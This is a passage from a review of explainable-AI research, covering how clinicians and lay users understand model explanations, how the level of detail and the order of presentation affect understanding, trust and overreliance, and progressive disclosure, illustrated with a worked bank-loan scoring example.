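Clinicians and the people who build their software tend to disagree about what an explanation should contain. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it in their normal work. The AI experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance measures. If the same is true of lending, a developer would tell the loan officer how accurate the system is across all applicants, when she wants to know whether a score of 35 justifies phoning the applicant's employer.

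Sixteen interviews are too few to establish how common these views are, but they suggest that "clinician" is a broad category, because what the clinicians needed to know varied with their roles and the clinical situation. The clinicians also experimented with AI systems at work and so developed practical expertise that a questionnaire about formal AI training would miss.

Patients may want different explanations from physicians. A clinical scenario study described in the news report *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations in terms of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations. That would make sense if patients mainly want to know what could change their result, but greater satisfaction doesn't show that they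 understood the explanations better.

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, clinicians found counterfactuals less helpful than feature attributions for understanding a model. Their average agreement that an explanation had increased their understanding was 0.74 for attributions, 0.55 for counterfactuals and 0.52 for rules. Individual ratings for each style varied by about 0.9 to 1.05 around these averages, so ratings for the three styles overlapped heavily. The case being explained also affected the ratings. These ratings measured perceived understanding, so they don't show whether the clinicians could have predicted what the model would do.

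People with more experience do not always have different attitudes to AI, either. In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and surveyed 41. Respondents trusted AI more for administrative work than for direct clinical decisions, regardless of their clinical experience, experience with AI or AI literacy. They ranked clinical validation and bias above explainability as reasons for trust, but still wanted explanations. A survey this small could easily have missed modest differences between groups.

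### The case against fine personalisation

Tailoring an explanation to a profession is fairly simple because an employer already knows who its doctors and analysts are. Tailoring it to an individual's age, personality and experience would require much more information about each reader. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, tested whether such information would be useful and found little sign that it would.

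In one study, 149 people imagined working for a social media company that used AI to flag toxic comments. They had 20 minutes to check as many of 100 comments as they could. For each comment, the screen showed the AI's classification, its confidence and a feature attribution listing the ten most important words and their weights. Participants could change the classification, adjust the weights or add words they thought mattered.

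Afterwards, the participants took a 12-question test, worth up to 15 marks, on how the system worked. They also rated their own understanding and their trust in the system. Nimmo and colleagues then checked whether these results were related to age, gender, self-rated experience with AI and five personality traits.

Only age and openness, a trait that includes curiosity and interest in new ideas, predicted test scores, and both were linked to lower scores. After accounting for personality, each extra year of age was associated with a score 0.055 marks lower, or about 1.7 marks between a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old. Each additional point of openness on a seven-point scale was associated with a score about half a mark lower. Age and all five personality traits together explained only about 11% of the variation in scores. None of the characteristics reliably predicted how much people engaged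 with the explanations.

(A later paper on the same question cites this study as evidence that older people are better at comprehending explanations, which reverses the finding.)

Nimmo and colleagues are doubtful about their result for openness because their personality questionnaire had only ten items for five traits, so it measures openness less robustly than longer questionnaires do. The result for age is firmer but hard to interpret. Some test questions were about the interface, such as how to add a word, so older participants may have scored lower because of unfamiliarity with this kind of software rather than poorer understanding of the explanation.

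The experiment also illustrates why a test is necessary. How well people thought they understood the system had almost no correlation with their test scores (0.014). People who felt they understood it tended to trust it slightly more (0.204).

Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and they warn that personalisation could become a "rabbit hole". They suspect that researchers study age and personality partly because recruitment platforms make these data easy to get. A long questionnaire to collect such data is also worth filling in only for a system that someone will use repeatedly. Even if the bank knew that an officer was 60, it would not yet have evidence on which chart a 60-year-old needs.

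They accept that data scientists, subject specialists and regulators might need different explanations, and they want researchers to study these broad groups first. The large gap between physicians and the public in the skin disease experiment supports that priority.

### A second attempt with other measures

In *Explain it Like I'm Me*, Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025) tried to confirm the result with more careful measures. They used a 44-item personality questionnaire and a ten-question test of AI knowledge, and asked participants about their experience. Their final sample also happened to be 149 people.

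Participants predicted whether each of eight people in American census data from 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year, first without help and then with an AI's predictions and charts showing how much each feature had contributed to each one. Khadar and colleagues chose people whose incomes were hard for the AI to predict, and it was right about only four of the eight.

| | Nimmo and colleagues | Khadar and colleagues |
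|---|---|---|
| Measure of AI knowledge | Self-rating | Ten-question test and self-ratings |
| Range of AI knowledge | Mostly low | At least 50% on the test |
| Measure of domain knowledge | None | None |
| Comprehension test | 12 questions | None |
| Other outcomes | Engagement, perceived understanding, trust | Changed answers, reliance, confidence, trust |

In the first round of analysis, demographic details, experience and personality, each considered separately, again did not clearly predict any of the outcomes. When Khadar and colleagues combined them, people who scored higher on the knowledge test had slightly more confidence in the AI, by about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 6 for each extra correct answer.

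Khadar and colleagues then tried statistical models that allow curved relationships, where confidence could, for example, peak among moderately conscientious people. More results were now statistically significant. People who scored higher on the knowledge test less often relied on the AI inappropriately, conscientiousness predicted changes in confidence, and gender predicted changes in trust. When the models also included interactions between characteristics, combinations of personality and experience predicted changes in trust and confidence.

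These results are suggestive at best, because testing many relationships will turn up some by chance. Khadar and colleagues had 12 characteristics and five outcomes, or 60 pairs. At the usual 5% threshold, about three pairs would look significant even if none of the characteristics mattered, and three were significant in the analysis of single characteristics. Two of those also passed a 1% threshold, where chance alone would produce fewer than one on average, so they may be real, but they would still need confirmation in a new sample.

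The knowledge test result is the most relevant to prior knowledge, but it was significant only at the 5% level. Its fitted curve was almost a straight line, so the usual failure to account for curved relationships does not explain why the result did not appear in the earlier models.

Khadar and colleagues reach a different conclusion than Nimmo and colleagues. They attribute the contradictory findings to poor measurement and recommend following people as their experience grows. They also noticed that personal characteristics seemed to matter more in studies where explanations taught people how a system behaved, such as why a recommendation appeared, than in studies of consequential decisions. Someone who wants to learn about a system may use the same explanation differently from someone who has to decide on a loan.

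### Relevant knowledge or general traits

Neither experiment measured domain knowledge. Nimmo and colleagues chose online comments because judging them requires no special training, and Khadar and colleagues chose incomes for a similar reason. These choices were sensible for studying the general public, but they leave out the knowledge that a loan officer or physician would use to catch a mistake. Participants in the income study said that without AI help they relied on education, working hours and occupation, and on intuition and personal experience. No one tested whether their ideas about the task were accurate.

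The explanations about toxic comments may also have been too simple for prior knowledge to make much difference. In Nimmo and colleagues' example, one insult has a weight of 0.829 and no other word has more than 0.030, so almost any fluent reader of English can see why the AI flagged the comment. The bank's chart, with its hidden baseline and four bars, is harder to understand.

Participants in the toxic comments study knew little about AI. They rated their experience at 3.15 on average on a scale from 0 to 10, and nobody gave a rating above 6. The finding that experience made no difference therefore comes from people whose limited experience varied only slightly, and none of them resembled the bank's analyst. The income study had the opposite gap, because it excluded anyone who got less than half of the knowledge test right.

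Self-ratings are a doubtful measure of knowledge. In the income study, people's self-rated knowledge of machine learning correlated at 0.827 with the hours they said they had spent on it, but at only 0.287 with their test scores. Excluding the lowest scorers probably weakened the correlation with test scores, but the gap is still wide.

People who reported more experience were more likely to say they leaned towards the AI's opinion (correlations of about 0.3), although the AI did no better than chance on these eight cases. But people with higher test scores relied on it inappropriately less often. A system that asked users how much they knew about AI, and then gave the confident ones less help, could easily give it to the wrong people.

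### Could these studies have detected modest effects?

Nimmo and colleagues calculated that they had enough participants to detect an effect size of 0.15. On the scale usually used for this kind of analysis, that means the participants' characteristics together explain about 13% of the variation in an outcome. The researchers acknowledge that they could have missed very small effects.

For a simpler comparison, suppose that half of 149 people are novices and half are experts. If the groups' true average scores differ by half a standard deviation, a study of this size has about an 85% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If they differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, the chance is only about 23%. Nimmo and colleagues' sample was far from evenly split, so they could not compare real novices with real experts, whatever the size of the effect.

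For example, they estimated that each additional point of AI experience lowered the test score by 0.13 marks, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.58 to a gain of 0.32. If the relationship is linear, someone who rated their experience at 8 could score between 2.9 marks lower and 1.6 marks higher, out of 15, than someone who rated it at 3. The result is compatible with no effect or with a substantial effect in either direction.

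Such results are also hard to use for or against personalisation, because everyone in these experiments got the same kind of explanation. Personalisation is worthwhile only if different people do best with different explanations. Suppose the officer and the analyst each answer six of ten questions correctly after studying the bank's chart. Their equal scores would not show that background is irrelevant, because a note about baselines might raise the officer's score to eight and do nothing for the analyst, while a note about lending might do the reverse.

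Detecting whether a change to an explanation helps one group of readers more than another takes at least two versions of the explanation and two kinds of reader. The researcher measures how much the second version helps each group, then compares the two gains. For an effect of a given size, this takes about four times as many participants as a simple comparison of two groups, because each gain has its own margin of error.

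Research on teaching gives an idea of how much the effect of an explanation might depend on what people already know. In the meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues, the effect of strong support differed by 0.933 standard deviations between novices and knowledgeable learners. An experiment with 149 people, split evenly between two versions of an explanation and two levels of knowledge, would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. If AI explanations produced a difference half as large, the same experiment's chance would fall to about 30%.

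## How the level of detail affects understanding and trust

Experiments that compare versions of an explanation often vary its level of detail, which researchers also call granularity. The term covers several different things, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

### What counts as detail

The bank could make its explanation of the refusal more detailed by covering more factors, such as all four inputs instead of income alone. It could replace "income counted heavily against her" with a precise figure, "−16 points". It could also widen the scope from this applicant to the whole system, or write more text.

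It could also change the size of the units. One bar labelled "reliability" could combine the missed payment (−5) with the long employment (+7), or separate bars could show the car loan and the credit card debt. Larger units make a chart quicker to read but can hide the effects of individual factors. The "reliability" bar would show +2, so the officer would not see that the missed payment had counted against the applicant.

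Each of these can change without the others. A page-long explanation may cover only one factor, such as the applicant's income, while a two-sentence explanation may give the bank's whole scoring rule for all applicants.

### The same refusal at three levels

| Level | What the officer sees | What she can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Refuse, mainly because of low income. | Which factor counted most |
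| Medium | Refuse: 35 points, and approval takes 50. A typical applicant gets 58. Income −16, debts −9, missed payment −5, long employment +7. | How far each factor moved this score from a typical one |
| Full | The medium version, plus the scoring rule and the typical applicant's details (income £46,000, debts £3,000, no missed payments, four years in the job). | The score of any applicant |

Suppose the applicant asks whether she would be approved if she cleared her debts and stayed in her job for three more years. The short version doesn't help the officer answer. The medium version shows that her debts lowered her score by 9 points compared with a typical applicant's, but not how many points she would gain by clearing them or by working another year. With the full version, the officer can work out that her score would be 35 + 12 + 3 = 50, which is just enough for approval.

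The full version also gives her more numbers to keep track of, even though the bank's rule is unusually simple. A full account of a model with hundreds of inputs could run to many pages. Designers therefore have to trade faithfulness to the system against how easily people can remember and use the explanation. Newer methods have the same problem. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* that one technique for explaining image classifiers covers more of what the model does than competing techniques, but produces explanations that people can find difficult.

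Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, distinguish two aspects of an explanation's faithfulness, soundness (how truthful each part is) and completeness (how much of the system it covers). "Income took off 16 points" is sound but incomplete. "The system refuses anyone who earns less than £38,000" is unsound. It gives the right result for people who are typical in every other respect, but someone on £30,000 with eleven years in the job, no debts and no missed payments would score 52 and be approved. The rule also happens to give the right result for the applicant in the running example, so nothing in her file would alert the officer to the error.

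### Shortening an explanation by omission or by simplification

Kulesza and colleagues varied the soundness and completeness of explanations in a study of a music recommender. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs, read the explanations on paper and told a researcher why they thought the system had picked each song.

The system chose songs by combining the predictions of 100 decision trees. The soundest explanation described this process and showed some of the trees. A less sound one showed a single tree that imitated all 100, and the least sound showed a tree that used only one feature, such as loudness. To vary completeness, the researchers listed 5, 10 or 15 listeners with similar tastes, and showed some participants the system's confidence or a flow chart of the whole process. They scored each participant's understanding from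 0 to 10, based on the number of correct statements minus incorrect ones.

People given the most sound and complete explanations got three of the four best scores, while most of those given medium explanations scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overload people and the medium ones to work best. Sound but incomplete explanations also produced some of the worst scores. Complete but unsound ones produced the second-best average. People thought these were the most worth the effort of reading but trusted them least. One participant could not see why the system kept returning to loudness and ignoring everything else.

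Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness. Their study supports this only weakly, because each group had four or five people and the two qualities did not vary independently. Everyone with the least sound explanations also had the most complete ones, so that group's good scores could be due to completeness alone. The researchers also suggest that people with sound explanations neglected the flow chart because they were busy with the trees. But one of the two groups with sound explanations never received the flow chart, which may explain the difference.

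The sessions also lasted up to two hours, and a researcher asked participants about every song. A loan officer with a few minutes for each file might benefit less from the fullest explanation.

### What makes an explanation slow to use

Larger experiments have measured how much time extra detail adds. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people online for six experiments. Participants saw a system recommend food or medicine for an alien, with if-then rules as the explanation, and had to check whether the recommendation followed from the rules. The researchers used aliens so that nobody could rely on knowledge of cooking or medicine.

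The experiment varied the number of lines from two to ten, the number of terms in each recommendation, how often a condition recurred and the number of new concepts, which were defined terms. For example, one rule defined "windy" as the alien checking the news or coughing, and a later rule used that word. Other participants saw rules with the same meaning but with the condition written out in full each time. The table shows the estimated effect of each change on how long people took to reach a correct answer.

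| Change to the explanation | Food (seconds) | Medicine (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 |
| One more term in the recommendation | +1.3 | +1.7 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 |
| Writing concepts out instead of defining them | −15.3 | −11.8 |
| One more repetition of a condition | +2.4 | +2.1 |

Lengthening the explanation from two lines to ten added roughly 30 seconds in the food task and lowered people's ratings of the explanation by about 1.3 points on a ten-point scale. The effects of the number of lines and concepts are well established here, while those of extra terms and repetitions are smaller and less certain.

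Accuracy changed much less. After correction for the number of tests, only two effects on accuracy were significant, both in the medicine task. Longer explanations lowered accuracy, but new concepts raised it. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that complexity sometimes makes people think more carefully. They also told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, so harder explanations were likely to make participants slower rather than less accurate.

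Defined terms unexpectedly slowed people down. A defined term combines several conditions in one word, much as a schema does, but these terms were new to everyone. If the bank defined "stretched" as owing more than a third of one's income, the analyst would have to keep going back to the definition. The officer, who has probably used the word for years, might understand it faster than the figures.

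*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to forward simulation and to questions about whether changing the inputs would affect whether an answer was correct. New concepts again affected performance more than repetition did in all the tasks.

### Measuring the complexity of a chart

Counting lines of text does not work for charts, so *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) counts what a reader has to take in visually. It uses generalised additive models, which calculate a separate contribution from each input and add them up. The bank's scoring rule is a simple case in which every contribution is a straight line, but contributions can also be curves. For example, extra years of employment might add points at first and then make no further difference.

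A bar chart of average effects is easy to read but leaves out the curves. Line charts show the curves accurately, but Brian Lim, one of the researchers, calls them "overly tedious for people to read" in NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI*. COGAM mixes the two formats in three steps.

First it counts "visual chunks". A curve breaks into a new chunk wherever it changes direction, so a curve with three turning points has four chunks. A straight line counts as α chunks and a bar as β chunks, and Abdul and colleagues estimated both weights from how long people took to read and memorise charts. The cognitive load of the whole chart is then proportional to

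N + αL + βB

where N is the number of chunks in all the curves, L the number of straight-line graphs and B the number of bars.

Next, the program simplifies the model by smoothing a curve, replacing it with a straight line that can be shown on a bar chart, or removing the input altogether. It works through the inputs, making whichever simplification looks best at each step. A separate setting controls how strongly it penalises wiggly curves. Finally, the designer compares the versions and picks one with an acceptable load and accuracy.

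Suppose a new version of the bank's system has curves for income, debts and employment, with three, one and two turning points respectively. That makes 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 chunks. Smoothing the income curve to one turning point reduces it from four chunks to two. If the other two inputs become bars, and each bar counts as half a chunk, the total falls to 3. The bank would then check how much accuracy the system had lost.

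Abdul and colleagues tested the method in simulations on four datasets and in a study with 398 users. They found that it could lower cognitive load without losing accuracy, or raise accuracy without adding to the load. The steepness of the trade-off therefore varies, because a designer can remove some wiggles from a curve with little loss of accuracy. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2025), Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues studied how the shape of such curves relates to cognitive load in 57 participants.

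The formula gives the same load for every reader, which is a limitation if prior knowledge matters. An officer who already knows that extra years of employment eventually stop mattering could take in that curve at a glance, while the analyst would have to read it piece by piece.

The breadth of the concepts in an explanation can matter as well as their number. *Crowdsourcing and Evaluating Concept Driven Explanations of Machine Learning Models* (Mishra and Rzeszotarski, 2021) reports experiments in which people were better at estimating a model's predictions when explanations struck a balance between coarse and fine concepts. At the bank, "finances" would be a coarse concept and "balance on a store card" a fine one.

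### Understanding a model but missing its mistakes

An explanation that helps people predict a system can make them worse at noticing the system's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* with models that predicted house prices. The models behaved identically, but people saw either few or many inputs, and the model's workings were either visible ("clear") or hidden ("black box").

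Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants in total. As expected, people who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output (forward simulation). But they did not follow the model's predictions any more closely when doing so would have helped them. They were also less able to detect and correct the model's large mistakes. The researchers think information overload is the likely reason.

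Suppose a clerk at the bank enters the applicant's income as £300,000 instead of £30,000. The system then gives the applicant 11 + 300 + 11 − 12 − 5 = 305 points. An officer who sees only the file and the recommendation may wonder why someone with that income needs the loan. If she also has the scoring rule, she may spend her time checking the sum, which is correct, and miss the error in the income.

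This result counts against the assumption that a better score on a comprehension test leads to better decisions. It is still compatible with the theorems of Chen and colleagues, because people can use their intuitions about a task only if they have attention to spare.

### What readers add to an explanation

People who read a short explanation may also assume things it doesn't say. They tend to feel that they understand something in far more depth than they do, which is called the illusion of explanatory depth. In the study by Kulesza and colleagues, every participant at some point assumed that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a complete list of its inputs.

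In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2025) measured such mistakes in 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw four types of explanation, one at a time, for a system's estimate of someone's risk of disease. For each type, they judged one statement that the explanation could settle and one that it could not. They could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer", and "cannot infer" was always correct for the second statement.

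When an explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, people were right 85% of the time with a map of how the prediction changed as two inputs varied, 68% with a chart of each input's overall importance, 53% with a counterfactual and 50% with the complete model. They were much worse at recognising when an explanation didn't give enough information. Their best result was 39%, with counterfactuals, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

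A chart of overall importance shows how much a model relies on body mass index, but not whether a higher index raises or lowers the risk. People often inferred a direction anyway. A counterfactual can mislead the officer at the bank in a similar way. The officer may read that the applicant would be approved if she cleared her £12,000 debt and earned £3,000 more, and conclude that debt was the main problem, although income took off more points.

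People who misread the importance chart or the complete model in this way were also more confident than those who recognised the explanation's limits. Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading, but their results support a narrower claim. Counterfactuals were hard to understand and the least misleading. The complete model was also hard to understand, but it was not significantly less misleading than the two easy types, and people still inferred things from it that it did not show.

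The test may exaggerate the problem. Each statement suggested an inference that a participant might never have made unprompted. On average, people chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times in eight, although it was correct four times, so some may just have been reluctant to choose it.

Prior knowledge helped only a little. People with a background in science or technology did slightly better on the statements that an explanation could settle, with 2.74 correct out of four compared with 2.46 for those without one. Neither they nor people who said they knew more about machine learning were reliably better at recognising missing information. More educated participants did better on both measures.

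A warning about everything that an explanation leaves out would be too long to read. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose pairing explanations so that each covers the other's gaps. The second explanation should add something new, differ in granularity where that helps, avoid repetition, and share enough with the first for people to connect them. They express the benefit of adding explanation Y to explanation X as

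IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in explanation Y, and I(X; Y) is the amount that explanations X and Y share. The two should overlap slightly. A counterfactual overlaps too much with a list of if-then rules and too little with a chart of overall importance.

Their preferred example combines a counterfactual with a feature attribution. The bank officer would see from the attribution that income counted for more than debt, and from the counterfactual that clearing the debt is not enough on its own.

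The proposal includes no procedure for measuring the overlap, so the formula is more a guide to thinking than a measurement. Xuan and colleagues had not yet tested the pairs of explanations on users, and they acknowledge that two explanations could increase cognitive load. The experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues are a reason to take that risk seriously.

### Trust, and whether moderate detail is best

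The common advice to give a moderate amount of detail draws heavily on one experiment on trust. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied an online course in which students graded each other's essays and an algorithm calculated the final grade. Each student saw one of three levels of explanation and then rated their trust in the system.

Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally at every level of explanation. Those who got a lower grade than they expected trusted it less if they were given little explanation. Explaining the grading procedure removed this loss of trust, but adding more information about the result brought it back. Kizilcec concluded that designers should aim for "not too little and not too much" transparency.

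The experiment had 103 students, according to WARC, a marketing research service. If they were split evenly, only about 34 saw each version, and the effect depends on the students in each group whose grades were disappointing. The experiment also measured trust rather than understanding. Lower trust isn't necessarily worse, because a student who sees more of the calculation may find a good reason to doubt it.

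Other studies found that trust kept rising with detail. People who received the fullest explanations from the music recommender trusted them most. Narayanan and colleagues describe a study by Bussone and colleagues (2015) in which very detailed explanations from a clinical system increased trust but also led to overreliance, while short explanations or none prevented overreliance but reduced trust. A designer who chose the level of detail based on trust would have picked the version that led clinicians to follow bad advice.

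In *Is More Always Better?* (2022), Chatti, Guesmi and colleagues tested whether the best level of detail depends on the reader. Their system recommended tweets to 31 researchers and students based on the topics of the participants' publications. The basic explanation highlighted the matching topic and gave a similarity score, the intermediate one showed how closely each of the reader's interests matched each keyword in the tweet, and the advanced one showed the algorithm's steps. Each participant rated all three explanations on seven qualities, including transparency, trust and satisfaction.

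The researchers also measured six personal characteristics by questionnaire. People who knew more about AI and recommender systems found the basic and intermediate explanations more efficient than people who knew less did. People less familiar with data charts trusted the system more as detail increased, while those more familiar with them trusted it most with the intermediate version. Domain knowledge, here knowledge of Twitter, made no significant difference to how people rated the levels of detail.

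Chatti and colleagues conclude that there is no universal rule about the right amount of detail. Their evidence linking particular kinds of reader to particular levels of detail is weak. They tested 42 possible links and found six, all with p-values between 0.03 and 0.05, so none would survive a correction for the number of tests. As in the income study by Khadar and colleagues, some of the links could be due to chance.

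The advanced explanation also had faults unrelated to its level of detail. It used made-up example values instead of the reader's own data, and some of the lettering was too small to read. People who enjoy demanding mental work were less satisfied with it than others, and most of the complaints about it came from them. They may have wanted more detail than it gave. None of the ratings measured comprehension.

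The claim that moderate detail is best summarizes a few studies and is not a general result. Kizilcec's finding about disappointed students and Mishra and Rzeszotarski's finding about concepts support it, but the medium explanations did badly in Kulesza and colleagues' music study. The studies also defined "medium" differently. For Kizilcec it meant describing a procedure, for Mishra and Rzeszotarski it concerned the size of concepts, and for Kulesza and colleagues it meant one decision tree and ten similar listeners. Even if the medium level had performed best in all of them, a designer would not know what to include in a medium explanation.

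Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that an explanation's level of detail should match the reader's expertise. The research on teaching makes this plausible, but they offer it as a design principle rather than an experimental result. The alien tasks cannot test it because they were designed to make prior knowledge useless.

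Readers' needs can also change from one case to the next. In the tweet study, most participants who commented on the levels liked being able to choose, and one said that more detail would be worth reading if a recommendation went wrong. The loan officer might be content with one line for an obvious refusal but want the whole calculation when the advice surprises her.

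## Delivering an explanation in steps

A gradual explanation gives the simpler parts first and the detail later, so a designer does not have to choose one level of detail for every case. The steps can follow the reader's requests, a fixed teaching order, the structure of the rule being explained or the turns of a conversation. Researchers have tried all of these, but they have seldom compared them with giving people the same content all at once.

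### Showing more only on request

Progressive disclosure means showing a short explanation first and more only when the user asks. Designers of early word processors hid advanced commands so that beginners made fewer mistakes at first and learned the program more easily. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, proposed progressive disclosure for AI explanations after two studies in which full transparency disappointed many users.

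The E-meter was a web page that rated how positive or negative a text was as someone typed it. It had a list of 600 words, each with a positive or negative weight, and added up the weights of those that appeared. On average, its ratings differed from writers' own by about 16 points out of 100. One version had only a gauge that moved towards green or red. The other also coloured the listed words in the text, so that writers could see which ones had moved the gauge.

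Before using either version, 74 people watched animations of both with Latin filler text. They expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate, rating it 4.57 on average, compared with 4.24 for the gauge alone. Each person then wrote at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience with each version. Afterwards, 37 people preferred each version, and ratings of trust and accuracy did not differ significantly.

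Thirteen people complained that the colours distracted them, although the two versions got almost the same scores on a standard workload questionnaire. Others noticed mistakes. One person's most negative thought was in the word "isolated", which the program had marked as unimportant. The version with only a gauge ran the same model and made the same kind of mistake, but nobody could see it. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the gauge thought it used the whole context of their writing, but it only added up single words.

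Springer and Whittaker see some benefit in hiding errors at first, because a simple picture helps people understand roughly how the system works. That may be harmless for a mood gauge, but a loan officer who overestimates a system because she can't see its mistakes is likely to follow bad advice.

In the second study, 12 students thought aloud as they used the E-meter. Half saw the colours while typing, and the other half saw only the gauge until they had finished, then pressed a button to see how the program had calculated the rating. Several thought too many words were coloured and wanted only the few that carried the most emotion. Some thought the program was wrong to treat "I" as slightly negative, although psychologists have linked frequent use of the word to low mood.

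Four students thought the colours contradicted the gauge because they had assumed that the program compared the number of positive and negative words. One had written a text with more green words than red ones and got a slightly negative rating, then worked out that "upset" counted for more than several mildly positive words. The loan officer could make the same mistake if she counted the bars on her chart instead of comparing their lengths. In such cases the explanation is faithful, but the reader doesn't know enough about AI to see that.

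One student, having seen all the coloured words, tried to press the button again and was annoyed that there was nothing more. This gave Springer and Whittaker the idea of several layers:

1. The rating alone.
2. A sentence saying that it comes from the positive and negative weights of the words.
3. The few words that counted most.
4. The other words that contributed.
5. How the researchers collected the data and how the model works.

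The bank could do much the same with its short, medium and full explanations. The two studies give reasons to try progressive disclosure, but they don't show that it works, because neither compared a layered explanation with one that showed everything at once. The students who waited for the colours also had only one extra layer, and a researcher was sitting with them.

### When readers do not ask

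Progressive disclosure relies on readers knowing when they need more explanation. Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026), in *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, argue that people often misjudge this. Using a framework by Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein, they suggest that people look for information when they expect it to help them act, make them feel better or improve their understanding.

All these expectations can be wrong. An officer who has found the system reliable may see no practical use in checking it, or may avoid reading a list of its limitations because it would make her uneasy. After months of using the system, she may also believe she knows how it works and skip the explanation when it does something odd.

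Suppose another applicant earns £34,000, has no debts, has been in her job for five years and has one missed payment on file. Her score is 11 + 34 + 5 − 5 = 45, so the system recommends refusal. The short explanation is "Refuse, mainly because of low income". This is true, since her income lowers her score by 12 points compared with a typical applicant's, and the missed payment lowers it by only 5. The explanation doesn't surprise the officer, so she doesn't open the full version. But the missed payment is a clerical error, and without it the applicant would score 50 and the system would recommend approval. The officer has the experience to recognise such an error, but the short explanation gives her no reason to look for one.

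A system therefore can't rely only on a reader's surprise to decide when to show more. The bank could also show the fuller explanation automatically whenever the advice would change if a single doubtful input were wrong.

People can also ask for too much explanation. Beretta and Rinzivillo describe someone who keeps asking a forecasting system why it predicts a bad outcome. The person believes the reasons will help to prevent it, but the outcome depends on things nobody in the conversation can change. Timing is even harder with AI agents, which carry out several actions in a row. Explaining the whole plan beforehand may overload the user, explaining during the work may interrupt it, and explaining afterwards is too late to prevent harm.

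The paper presents an argument but no new data, and its list of biases is long enough to account for almost any behaviour. For example, an exaggerated sense of control makes people ask too often, while faith in automation makes them ask too rarely. The theory does not yet predict which of these will happen with a particular reader and system, so it cannot yet help a designer.

### First impressions of a system

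What people see first can also affect how they judge a system later. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, tested this with 110 students who had to find out whether kitchen staff were following a set of rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards.

The students had 30 cooking videos and an AI system that searched them for actions, objects and places. The system was good at recognising some things, such as carrots, and bad at others, such as pineapples. Of the nine rules, four involved things it recognised well, four involved things it recognised badly, and one checked that the students were paying attention. About half of the students began with the system's strengths and the rest with its weaknesses. Roughly half of each group got explanations, which marked the parts of a video that the system's answer was based on and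 listed what it had detected there.

Students who saw the system's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules, but they underestimated how well the system recognised the things it was good at. Those who saw its strengths first judged those strengths more accurately but made more mistakes, probably because they accepted too many of the system's answers. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which early information has too much influence on later judgements. The effect was modest, with the order accounting for about 6% of the variation in mistakes.

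Explanations did not remove the effect or help students predict the system's output. Students had to say whether the system would match particular video frames to a search. On average, they were right 59.9% of the time with explanations and 60.1% without, while guessing would give 50%. But those with explanations were more confident in their predictions. They also made fewer searches for each rule, which could mean they worked more efficiently or stopped checking too soon.

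Neither order was better on every measure. A designer who wants people to appreciate what the system can do would start with its strengths, while one who wants fewer mistakes would start with its weaknesses. Nourani and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training people before they start real work, mainly on strengths but with occasional errors and explanations of why they happen.

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) reported two larger experiments, with 713 people in total, in which order mattered much less. The paper is about people who correct an AI model by correcting its explanations. In the kitchen study, by contrast, the students chose which videos to inspect and could not correct the system.

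In the new experiments, people saw blurred photographs with a box where an AI had supposedly found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. In the first experiment, each person saw 40 images, and the AI placed the box correctly on 60% of them. For some people, its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For others it fell from 80% to 40%, and for the rest it stayed at 60%.

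In the first experiment, the order had a small effect on how closely people agreed with the AI. It had no such effect in the second, where accuracy changed between two sessions separated by a pretend update to the model. In both experiments, the order had little effect on the quality of people's corrections and no effect on how accurate or trustworthy they thought the AI was.

These results may be compatible with those of the kitchen study. People can usually see whether a box surrounds a face, so each image gave them new evidence about the AI. Some errors were harder to notice in the kitchen study, because students would have had to look through the many videos the system had not matched to their search. Lending is more like the kitchen study, because an officer who approves a bad loan may not find out for years and may never learn whether someone she refused would have repaid. A bad or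 overly good first impression of the AI could therefore last longer in lending.

### Simple concepts before complex ones

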